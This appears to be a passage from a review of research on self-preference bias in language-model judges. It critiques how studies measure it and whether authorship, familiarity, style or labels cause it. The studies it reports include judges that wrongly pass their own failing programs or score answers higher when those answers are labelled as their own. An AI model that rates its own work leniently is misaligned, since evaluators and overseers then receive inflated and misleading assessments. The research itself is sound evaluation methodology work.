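A judge that agrees with people equally often in both cases scores 0, and a judge that always chooses its own answer scores 1. A judge that guesses also scores 0 (0.5 − 0.5), whereas guessing can look like bias in the DBG score. With human votes in place of gold votes, the measure equals LSP + ILSP − 1.

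The researchers used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, with the visitors' votes. Eight models whose answers appear in that data acted as judges. The counts for GPT-4 are:

| | People preferred GPT-4's answer | People preferred the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 chose its own | 1,852 | 160 |
| GPT-4 chose the other | 108 | 118 |
| Agreement with people | 94.5% | 42.4% |

GPT-4's bias was therefore 0.52, the highest of the eight models. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also had clearly positive scores, and three small models had slightly negative ones.

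In one disputed case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's response began with a disclaimer that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's began with the list. The human voter preferred the direct answer, and GPT-4, as judge, chose its own. Both lists were good, so the disagreement was about style.

In the same counts, GPT-4 chose its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 comparisons (89.9%) and people chose it in 1,960 (87.6%), a gap of only 2.3 points. People preferred the other answer so rarely that the 160 times GPT-4 wrongly chose its own make up more than half of those cases but only 7% of all comparisons.

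The measure assumes that a judge's wins and losses are equally easy to recognise. A model that wins 88% of its comparisons probably wins many by a wide margin and loses mostly close ones. Even a fair judge would then agree with people more often on the wins.

Mistaken votes have a similar effect. Suppose a model's answers are truly better on 95% of items, and each visitor votes for the worse answer 10% of the time. (Two such visitors would disagree on 18% of items, close to the one in five on MT-Bench.) These visitors would prefer the model's answer on 86% of items, about as often as the real visitors preferred GPT-4's. A faultless judge would agree with 99% of the votes for the model's answer but only 32% of the votes for the other answer, because most votes for the other answer are mistakes. Its bias score would be 0.67, higher than GPT-4's.

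GPT-4 may still be biased, but the score of 0.52 is weak evidence of it. Uninvolved judges could check this by comparing the same 2,238 pairs, since mistaken votes would lower their agreement on GPT-4's losses too.

### Regression on human scores

*Play Favorites* uses scores instead of choices. People and language-model judges score the same answers, and a regression, a standard method for separating the effects of several factors, estimates how much each judge adds to its own answers beyond what the human scores predict:

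judge's score = constant + leniency + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + dimension + error

- Leniency is how generously the judge scores answers in general.
- β (beta) is how closely the judge's scores follow the human scores.
- γ (gamma) is the self-bias. The variable "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise.
- λ (lambda) is the family bias. The variable "family" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote the answer and 0 otherwise.
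- Dimension allows for qualities, such as conciseness, on which judges' scores are generally higher or lower.

With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, a judge gives its own answer 0.65 and another model's answer 0.40 when people score both at 0.5. If people instead score the judge's answer at 0.3 and the other model's at 0.6, the judge gives them 0.49 and 0.48. These raw scores are almost equal, so the judge looks unbiased, although its self-bias is the same.

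In the data, nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral responded to 596 questions and summarisation tasks. Three trained annotators scored each of the 5,364 answers on six qualities, including helpfulness, completeness and factual correctness. The nine models then scored the answers on the same scales.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self-bias. Two older Claude models had almost none, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than the human scores predicted. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the scores of both Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias.

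These effects are small, at around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, and those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by only about 0.02, so a bias of this size could change which one ranks higher. Because the paper uses 90% confidence intervals, about one of the nine judges would appear biased by chance even if none were.

The regression depends heavily on accurate human scores. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. This statistic tends to be low when nearly all answers get high marks, and all three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time. Still, random errors in the human scores lower the estimate of β, so part of the real difference in quality appears as self-bias.

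Suppose a fair judge writes answers that are truly 0.04 better than other models', and errors in the human scores halve the estimate of β from 1 to 0.5. The human scores then account for only 0.02 of the difference in the judge's scores. The other 0.02 appears as self-bias, about the size the paper reports.

This error would make strong models look biased towards themselves and weak models biased against themselves. The results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B fit that pattern. However, Llama 3 8B's negative result comes largely from scores for faithfulness to the source text, where people saw little difference between the models, so errors in the human scores are unlikely to explain that result.

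The regression also assumes that people and judges share all preferences other than self-bias. The researchers tested this for answer length by adding it to the regression, which left the estimates almost unchanged. The main results also held when they replaced the human scores with scores from another family of models, and when they removed the weakest models' answers.

### Pairs of equal quality

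Yang and colleagues keep only pairs of answers of about equal quality, so they do not need to adjust for quality. Twenty models answered 100 instructions from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers averaged the two scores. A pair counts as equal if the averages differ by no more than 0.25.

The researchers say the method uses no gold standards, but the two scorers serve as gold judges. The scoring cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotation.

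Each judge then compares its own answers with equally good ones in both orders. The measure counts only firm choices, in which the judge picks the same answer both times:

self-preference = rate of firm choices for its own answer − baseline rate

For the baseline, the judge compares two other models' answers that score within 0.25 of each other and of the judge's own answer. The researchers label one answer the target and count how often the judge firmly chooses it.

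Subtracting this baseline corrects for position bias but, contrary to what Yang and colleagues write, does not remove general preferences for style or length. The baseline set contains each pair twice, once with each answer as the target. If the judge firmly prefers one answer, for whatever reason, it chooses the target in exactly one of the two cases. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge keeps its verdict when the answers swap positions.

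Suppose a judge always chooses the longer answer and always writes the longest one. It firmly chooses its own answer in every pair, and its baseline is 50%. The measure gives it a self-preference of 50 points, although it would treat any other model's long answers the same way.

The next table gives the results for all 20 models. The last column gives each judge's accuracy in the screening test, which has a pass mark of 80%.

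| Judge | Firmly chose its own | Baseline | Self-preference (points) | Correct on clear differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 | 82% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.8% | 41.8% | +18.1 | 78% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 | 85% |
| Grok-3-Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 | 85% |
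| GLM-4.5-Air | 51.0% | 41.5% | +9.5 | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.4% | 41.5% | +9.0 | 86% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 | 51% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 31.4% | 35.7% | −4.3 | 85% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 3.0% | 8.2% | −5.2 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% | 8.0% | −6.0 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.8% | 10.5% | −9.7 | 55% |
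| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.7% | 10.8% | −10.2 | 51% |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 | 84% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 | 84% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 | 83% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Seventeen of the 20 results are statistically significant, eight positive and nine negative. Of the 13 judges that passed the accuracy screen, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured other models' answers by more than 8 points, and three fell in between. Yang and colleagues conclude that capable judges are not necessarily fair.

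Something other than guessing, perhaps misread replies, may have caused GLM-4.5-Air's low accuracy in the screen. It was right on only 52% of the clear differences, which is close to chance, but its baseline implies that it kept its verdict after a swap on 83% of pairs. A judge that guessed at random would do so on 50%.

The results by task type are unreliable. For Qwen3-235B-Thinking on text generation, the paper reports a self-preference of 0.86 in one table and 0.34 in another.

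#### What "equal" means

The threshold of 0.25 is smaller than the usual disagreement between the two scorers. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, and by more than 0.25 on 51.6% of answers. Even after averaging the two scores for each answer, the measured difference between two answers has a typical error of about 0.4 points or more if the scorers' errors are independent. Many "equal" pairs must therefore differ by more than 0.25 in true quality.

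When one model usually writes better answers, these errors don't cancel, as they mostly would if they were random and the models were equally good. Suppose model A's answers average 9 and model B's average 8, and both get 8.5 on one question. That score is low for A and high for B, so A's probably includes some bad luck and B's some good luck. If three quarters of the variation in each model's scores reflects real quality, the best estimates of true quality are 8.625 for A and 8.375 for B. A fair judge would therefore tend to choose A, and if A were the judge, the measure would count this as self-preference.

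A stricter threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because two answers with identical average scores can still differ in quality. Yang and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold for thresholds from 0 to 0.75, but that test doesn't vary the accuracy of the scores.

Three experts also sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality. They agreed with the scorers 79.8% of the time on whether a pair was equal, which is encouraging because the pairs were deliberately difficult. But that figure combines equal and unequal pairs, so it does not show how many of the "equal" pairs the experts also considered equal.

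These random errors would make a strong writer look biased towards itself, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score is harder to attribute to them. A difference in taste could explain it. If GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro like Claude's answers more than Claude does, Claude will often reject its own answer in pairs they rated equal. The score would then reflect the scorers' preferences as much as Claude's.

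Gemini, one of the scorers, also comes from the same company as the two Gemma judges, Google, although Yang and colleagues state that they excluded the scorers' families. If Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, Gemma's "equal" pairs contain Gemma answers that are worse than the ones they are paired with, and the Gemma judges' true self-preference would be larger than the table shows.

#### Judging one dimension at a time

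To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The overall winner was the answer chosen on at least three of the five. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5%, but only four judges were included in that figure: LongCat-Flash-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the two Gemma models. LongCat's self-preference fell by 69.9%. If the 31.5% is the average of the four reductions, the other three averaged only about 19%.

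Accuracy on pairs with clear differences stayed about the same. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before the verdict did not consistently reduce self-preference, and sometimes raised it slightly.

The baseline for the 31.5% reduction is unclear. The paper describes the original method in one place as a single choice between two answers and in another as a separate score for each answer. If the researchers moved from separate scores to direct choices, the change of format may have caused part of the reduction.

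### Passing or failing separate criteria

A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as "the answer contains no commas". A judge that uses one doesn't have to compare two answers or choose a number on a scale. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether using a rubric prevents self-preference.

They start with the criteria that a model's answers truly fail, and calculate how often the judge wrongly passes them. They then divide the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for unrelated models' answers:

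self-preference ratio = wrong passes for its own answers / average wrong passes for unrelated models' answers

A lenient judge that wrongly passes 30% of failing answers, whether its own or other models', has a ratio of 1. If it passes 30% of its own failing answers but only 20% of other models', the ratio is 1.5. A second version of the ratio replaces the judge's own answers with those of related models.

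Twelve models wrote and judged answers on three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as the one about commas. For LiveCodeBench, the researchers turned 5,685 tests of computer programs into criteria. Programs can check every criterion in these two benchmarks. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 human-written criteria, many of them subjective. The next table shows the ratios for seven of the judges.

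| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 judges had ratios significantly above 1. On IFEval, 11 had ratios above 1, but only two significantly so. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 on IFEval has a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 2.53, so it may not favour itself there.

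Pombal and colleagues also had the open models judge the IFEval answers by direct comparison, and found much stronger self-preference than with rubrics. With rubrics, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Dropping the criteria on which judges often disagreed also reduced it.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failed programs 20 times as often as other models', but this ratio doesn't give either error rate. A judge that wrongly passes 40% of its own failures and 2% of other models' has a ratio of 20, and so does one that wrongly passes 2% and 0.1%. GPT-5 judged 97% of all LiveCodeBench criteria correctly, so its rate of wrong passes for other models must have been low, and dividing by a small number can produce a very large ratio.

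The ratio's weakest assumption is that a judge's own failures are as easy to detect as other models'. GPT-5 writes good programs, so its remaining mistakes may be subtle. To test this, the researchers grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was 13.7, 14.7 and 7.4 in the three hardest groups, all below 20 but still far above 1.

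GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 5.97 overall to 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest groups, and neither is clearly different from 1. Much of its apparent self-preference could therefore come from the difficulty of its failures.

Grouping by difficulty doesn't control for mistakes that a judge repeats. A model that misunderstands a programming problem may write a faulty program and then judge it correct. Other judges might find the fault easily, so the program would fall into an easy group. A fairer comparison would use other models' programs with the same fault, as in the proxy test that matched wrong answers.

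HealthBench has the additional problem that no program can check its criteria. Pombal and colleagues therefore used the majority vote of five of the judges as the correct verdict, so each of the five helped decide whether its own verdict was right. They acknowledge that this makes self-preference look smaller. GPT-5 was not on the panel, which may partly explain why its ratio is the highest.

To show the effect on benchmark scores, they compared each judge's HealthBench scores with the panel's and subtracted the judge's general leniency. GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B raised its own by 10.9. But six other judges also raised Gemma 3 4B's score, by 3 to 5 points, so part of the 10.9-point increase is probably not self-preference. After the same adjustment, most of the other judges scored GPT-5 lower than the panel did, so the increase it gave itself stands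 out more.

Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and on negative criteria, which subtract points for faults. It was weaker on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

### Medical rankings and image captions

Ansari and colleagues hold quality fixed by having different judges rank the same medical answer:

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

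A positive result means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. The average difference was 1.22 places out of a possible seven. It was 1.26 on 100 sampled questions that the judges ranked without scoring criteria, so the criteria did not cause the bias. In 200 simulated doctor-patient consultations, the average was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and did not clearly change with conversation length.

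The weakest assumption is that the other judges are as accurate as the judge under test. If an answer deserves first place, the other judges' mistakes can only move it down. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers almost a place higher than the others did, but its answers were also the best by the panel's ranking, so it may have judged them more accurately. This objection is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other judges put its answers near the middle, where mistakes can move an answer either way.

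Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, studied models that process both images and text. Twelve models wrote captions for 4,500 images and scored all 54,000 captions, both with and without human captions for reference. The researchers averaged the scores for each combination of judge and writer, and adjusted the averages in two steps:

1. They rescaled each judge's scores to the same mean and spread, which removes differences in strictness.
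2. They rescaled the scores that each writer received in the same way, which removes differences in quality.

The remainder measures how favourably a judge scores a writer relative to the other judges' scores for that writer. By this measure, all 12 models scored their own captions above average. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest result, 3.02 standard deviations, close to the maximum of about 3.3 possible with 12 judges. In some families, models also favoured captions by other models in the same family.

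The second step removes information about the size of the bias. If 11 judges give a writer exactly 0.70 after the first step and the writer gives itself 0.71, its result is the maximum, the same as if it had given itself 2.00. The method can show that a model scores itself unusually high compared with the other judges, but not whether the difference is large enough to change a ranking. Like the medical study, it treats the other judges' average as the true quality.

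### One judge under four measures

Suppose a judge prefers longer answers, whoever wrote them, and writes the longest answers itself. It is otherwise accurate, and its answers win most of their comparisons. Length doesn't affect the reference scores, which come from people and other models.

The error-rate measure would show strong self-preference. The judge would agree with people whenever its own answer was better, but would often reject a better answer because it was shorter. Regression would also show self-bias, but adding length as a variable would remove it. On equal-quality pairs, the judge would always pick the longer answer, which gives a self-preference of 50 points, as in the earlier example. A rubric whose criteria don't depend on length would give a ratio of about 1.

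Now suppose the judge has no preference for length but misunderstands one question in ten, and makes the same mistake when answering and when judging. Most of its losses would come from these questions, and it would choose its own answer on nearly all of them, so the error-rate measure would be close to its maximum. The rubric ratio would also be high, because the judge would pass its own failures but catch most of the failures by other models.

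Regression would show only a small self-bias, because it averages the few overrated answers with the many that the judge scored correctly. Equal-quality pairs would also show little, because GPT-5 and Gemini would give the misunderstood answers low scores, and few other answers would score low enough to pair with them.

In both cases, the judge would treat another model's answer the same way if that answer were as long or contained the same misunderstanding, so the preference does not arise because the judge wrote the answer.

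## Whether authorship causes the preference

A model that judges in a new conversation has no memory of writing either answer. Unless the prompt names the authors, authorship can affect the verdict only through the text. The judge might recognise its own writing and favour it for that reason. It might also favour wording it likes or conclusions it agrees with, which appear more often in its own answers. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing one at a time, but several of their experiments change more than one.

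### Training a model to recognise its own text

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from other text. Panickssery and colleagues measured it on news summaries. They used a prompt much like their preference prompt, but asked the model which summary it had written. GPT-4 gave the correct summary an average probability of 0.67 on XSUM and 0.75 on CNN/DailyMail, a second news dataset. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 stayed close to the 0.50 expected from guessing.

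The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 to pick out its own summaries, using 500 articles from one of two datasets, and tested it on other articles from both. As controls, they trained separate copies to pick the summary that was longer, had more vowels or was easier to read.

| Training of GPT-3.5 | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
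| Recognition, on XSUM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Recognition, on CNN | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Length, on CNN | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Vowel count, on CNN | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Recognition training included no information about which summary was better, yet it raised the self-preference score on XSUM from 0.58 to 0.90. The effect carried over to the other dataset. Panickssery and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that training had improved the models' summaries, since judges gave them an average score of only 0.46 against the originals.

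The control results fall on the same line of preference against recognition. The paper counts this as evidence that the training procedure did not create the link, but the results also suggest another explanation. After GPT-3.5 had learned to pick the longer CNN summary, its recognition score was 0.17 and its preference score 0.19, although neither prompt mentions length. It had probably learned to answer any prompt in this format with the longer summary, and its own summaries were usually shorter. A model trained to answer "which did you write?" could also give the same answer to "which do you prefer?". The two scores would then rise together even if recognition does not affect an ordinary judge's preferences.

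The experiment therefore shows that training a model on one question changes its answers to the other. Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes self-preference. The evidence also comes mainly from GPT-3.5, because the published scores for Llama 2 are inconsistent. After recognition training on XSUM, Llama 2's mean recognition score is 0.45 in one table, which is below chance, but in another table it is right on 65% of pairs and wrong on 8%.

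Later studies compared recognition and preference without training the judges. Mahbub and Feng looked at reading questions on which the judge's answer was wrong and the other answer was right. Whether a judge claimed the wrong answer as its own correlated at 0.63 with whether it preferred that answer. Pombal and colleagues took nine open-weight judges' verdicts on programs the judges had written, and split them by whether the judge recognised the program as its own. On programs they recognised, the judges wrongly passed failed tests 1.88 times as often as on unrelated models' programs. On programs they did not recognise, the ratio was 0.72. The difference was smaller on medical answers (1.01 and 0.78), and too small to be clear on instruction-following (1.16 and 1.09).

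These correlations have an alternative explanation. A judge that can't identify who wrote an answer may label it as its own because it matches the answer the judge would have given. That match would then cause both the label and the preference.

### Predictable text

The main rival to recognition is familiarity, which researchers measure with perplexity. Perplexity is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of n tokens, it is:

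perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(token | the text before it))

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their geometric mean is 0.25, so the perplexity, which is the reciprocal, is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Models tend to write tokens that they consider likely, so their own text usually has low perplexity for them.

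*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* tests this explanation on the Chatbot Arena conversations. The researchers grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity, then compared how often judges and human voters chose each answer. Four of the six judges they could test responded to perplexity more strongly than people did.

They then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that did not. For the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. The paper concludes that judges favour familiar text whoever wrote it, and favour their own text because it is familiar.

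The test leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the highest bias score, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate its perplexity. The researchers added newer Llama models, which also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did. But the data contained no answers from those models, so the test could not show whether they gave their own text an extra advantage. Predictable answers may also differ from others in length or subject, and the comparison does not control for this.

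Pombal and colleagues also sorted the answers into four groups by how predictable they were to each judge. If familiarity explained all self-preference, a judge would pass its own failures no more often than other models' failures within the same group. In the most predictable group, the ratio of these two rates was 0.94 for instruction-following, 1.03 for medical answers and 1.48 for programs (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). Familiarity could therefore account for the instruction-following result and nearly all of the medical one, but apparently not for the programs. However, the judges' own programs may still have been more predictable than the others in that group. Little can be concluded from the less predictable groups, where one interval runs from 0 to 44.

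Chae and colleagues use their blind test with story elements to argue against familiarity as the cause of self-preference. The models' selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify the model from its selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Yet the eight more discriminating judges showed no clear self-preference. This is evidence against a preference for familiar choices, but the models chose the sentences without writing them, so the test doesn't show whether judges prefer familiar wording.

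### Rewriting both answers in one style

If judges favour their own style, giving both answers the same style should reduce the gap. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair to be either "attractive" or humorous, then measured the DBG score again.

| Judge | New style | DBG score before | DBG score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
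| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

All four scores fell, but random guessing could explain the large drop for Llama-3.1-8B. If rewriting raised this model's gold win rate from 31.3% to 42.8%, guessing alone would produce the published scores of 18.7 and 7.2. Such a rise is plausible because DeepSeek-V3 is a much stronger writer and may have corrected mistakes in Llama's answers.

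To check that rewriting had kept the meaning, the researchers converted answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct into lists of numbers that represent meaning and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. The original and rewritten answers largely overlapped. Such a map would show a change of topic but probably not a corrected error. It also covers a stronger model than the one whose score fell the most. The other scores in the table fell by only 0.8 to 2.5 points, or about 4 to 13 verdicts in 500. Style may well matter, but this experiment is weak evidence that it does.

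The same paper tests whether two models favour themselves less after training on the same data. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on UltraChat-200k, a set of conversations, and had each judge both models' answers. The paper gives two different pairs of scores for comparison but labels both "Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct". One pair probably belongs to the versions without post-training, which the researchers then trained on UltraChat.

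| Version | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Probably without post-training | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| Trained on UltraChat | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Post-trained by their own developers | 6.1 | 7.6 |

The UltraChat versions have lower scores than either comparison pair, so the overall direction of the effect does not depend on the labels, but its size does. Qwen's score fell by one point under one reading of the labels and by 6.5 under the other. Training on shared data also changes how well the models write and judge, and either change could affect the score.

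The judges may still favour their own style despite the fall. If both models now write in a similar style, that preference helps both answers and mostly cancels out. This would fit the preference leakage that Li and colleagues found between some judges and models trained on those judges' outputs.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also examined attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of its input. Llama-3.1-8B and its post-trained version each gave their own answers more attention than the other model gave them. The researchers suggest that this difference contributes to self-preference. But they did not test whether changing the attention changed the verdicts, so the difference could equally be a side effect of familiarity.

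### Disguising the judge's answer

Authorship obfuscation changes an answer to hide who wrote it while keeping its meaning. Mahbub and Feng had Llama-3.3-70B replace two words with synonyms in the explanation accompanying the judge's answer, and left the other answer unchanged. The next table gives results for four judges. Its last two columns show how often each judge chose the right answer when its own was wrong.

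| Judge | Recognised its own answer, before | After | Chose the right answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% | 7.1% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% | 65.9% | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 76.2% | 72.9% | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% | 42.8% | 60.6% | 63.9% |

Recognition fell and accuracy rose for every judge, as the recognition explanation predicts. But Mistral's accuracy rose about twice as much as any other judge's, although its recognition fell by only about one point. Before the change, Mistral and GPT-oss also kept their wrong answers almost equally often, although Mistral recognised its own answers 8% of the time and GPT-oss 76%. Mistral's figure is so far below chance that position bias or some other problem may have affected it. Still, a judge can apparently keep its own wrong answers without being able to recognise them.

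To check whether the synonyms had made the answers worse, Mahbub and Feng hired 30 people to compare the original and altered versions of 500 answers, and found no difference in quality. They also tested each judge on altered answers from other models. The judges' preferences changed more when the altered answer was their own.

The effect is therefore specific to the judge's own text, but familiarity could still explain it. Replacing a word with a synonym that the judge would not have chosen makes the text less predictable to the judge. Mahbub and Feng took the idea from programs that detect a model's writing by measuring how much small changes raise its perplexity. Their experiment cannot show whether the judge failed to recognise the altered text or found it less familiar.

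The disguise also affects correct answers. Across all pairs with exactly one right answer, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by up to 5.4 points, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

Mahbub and Feng expected a more thorough disguise to work better, so they had the judge rewrite the other model's answer in its own words, which put both answers in the judge's style. But recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. They conclude that once the answers shared a style, the judge favored the one whose conclusion it agreed with. Alternatively, the judge may have weakened the argument for a conclusion it disagreed with while rewriting it. Using a neutral model for the rewriting could rule this out.

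They also swapped the explanations, pairing the judge's wrong choice with the other model's explanation and the right choice with an explanation written by the judge. The three stronger judges moved towards the right choice, following their own writing even though it now supported a conclusion they had rejected. The two weaker judges moved the other way. This test separates wording from belief better than the paraphrasing does, but the stronger judges may also have written better explanations.

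Recognition explains the programming results less well. Mahbub and Feng had another model restyle programs by Llama-3.3-70B without changing their output on the tests. When Llama judged its own faulty programs against correct ones by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the restyling raised its accuracy from 22.7% to 54.5%, while its recognition rate barely changed (13.6% before and 14.3% after). The accuracy figures match 5 and 12 correct verdicts out of 22, so the sample is small. Still, the result suggests that a change of style can affect a verdict without making the author harder to recognise.

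Shared belief may also explain part of the strongest result in programming. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5, acting as a judge, wrongly marked as passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, compared with an average of about 2% for unrelated models. On 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own programs 5.5 times as often as Claude's. Using the same tests rules out differences between tests as the cause. But the two programs could fail a test for different reasons, and GPT-5 may have repeated the mistakes it made in writing its programs when it judged them.

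### False labels

Swapping the labels changes each summary's stated author without changing its text. The scores below are from Panickssery and colleagues' swapped-label test and show how strongly each judge preferred the summary it had actually written.

| Judge | Dataset | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 | CNN | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | XSUM | 0.61 | 0.46 |
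| GPT-3.5 | CNN | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 | XSUM | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 | CNN | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The average of the two scores measures the preference for the text, and half the difference measures the effect of the label. For GPT-4 on XSUM, the average is 0.525 and the label effect is 0.205, so GPT-4 mostly followed the label. On CNN, the average is 0.915 and the label effect is only 0.025, so it mostly followed the text. That preference could reflect the text's quality, which the experiment can't rule out without gold votes. The labels named the sources, so a source's reputation may also have influenced the verdicts.

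In an experiment published in August 2026, Chae and colleagues showed their ten judges one selection of story elements at a time, labelled either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", with no model named. For each judge, the researchers chose 40 pairs, each with one selection by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally in the blind test. The judges scored every selection under both labels, so half the labels were false. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

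| Who really made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points, whoever had made it. The true source made almost no difference, but the researchers had chosen pairs that scored equally when judged blind, so this doesn't show that judges are unbiased when selections are unlabelled.

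All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labeled "own" than when they were labeled "other". Compared with their blind scores, six judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised its scores for selections labeled "own" (+0.28), while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered its scores for those labeled "other" (−0.34). Comparing only the two labels, without the blind scores, would have hidden this difference between the judges.

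The effect also appeared on research proposals after another model had given them all a similar style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty by 0.24, but it lowered feasibility by 0.12. The label may lead a judge to expect a proposal that is more original but harder to carry out, since generosity alone would not have lowered the feasibility score.

These experiments show that a statement about authorship can change a judge's verdict, but not that judges infer authorship when the prompt leaves it out. Similarly, when Anthropic compared two judges in its audit of its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, the comparison could reveal leniency towards the model's own conduct, but not whether recognition, style or a label caused it.

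### Authorship, family or resemblance

Self-preference can mean that a judge favors its own answers, answers from its model family, or any text that resembles its own. The experimental evidence is stronger for some of these preferences than for others.

| Experiment | Definition it best supports |
|---|---|
| "Own" and "other" labels, by Chae and colleagues | Authorship, as the prompt states it |
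| Swapped names, by Panickssery and colleagues | Stated authorship for GPT-4 on XSUM, but not on CNN |
| Recognition training, by Panickssery and colleagues | Authorship, if the link also exists in untrained judges |
| Perplexity, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* | Resemblance in wording |
| Style rewriting and shared training data, by Chen, Wang and colleagues | Resemblance in style, weakly |
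| Synonyms, by Mahbub and Feng | Authorship or resemblance in wording |
| Paraphrasing by the judge, by Mahbub and Feng | Resemblance in belief |

None of these experiments shows that family has an effect separate from similarity. A judge that favours writing similar to its own would also favour related models, without identifying them as related. To test family separately, researchers would need related models that write differently and unrelated models that write alike.

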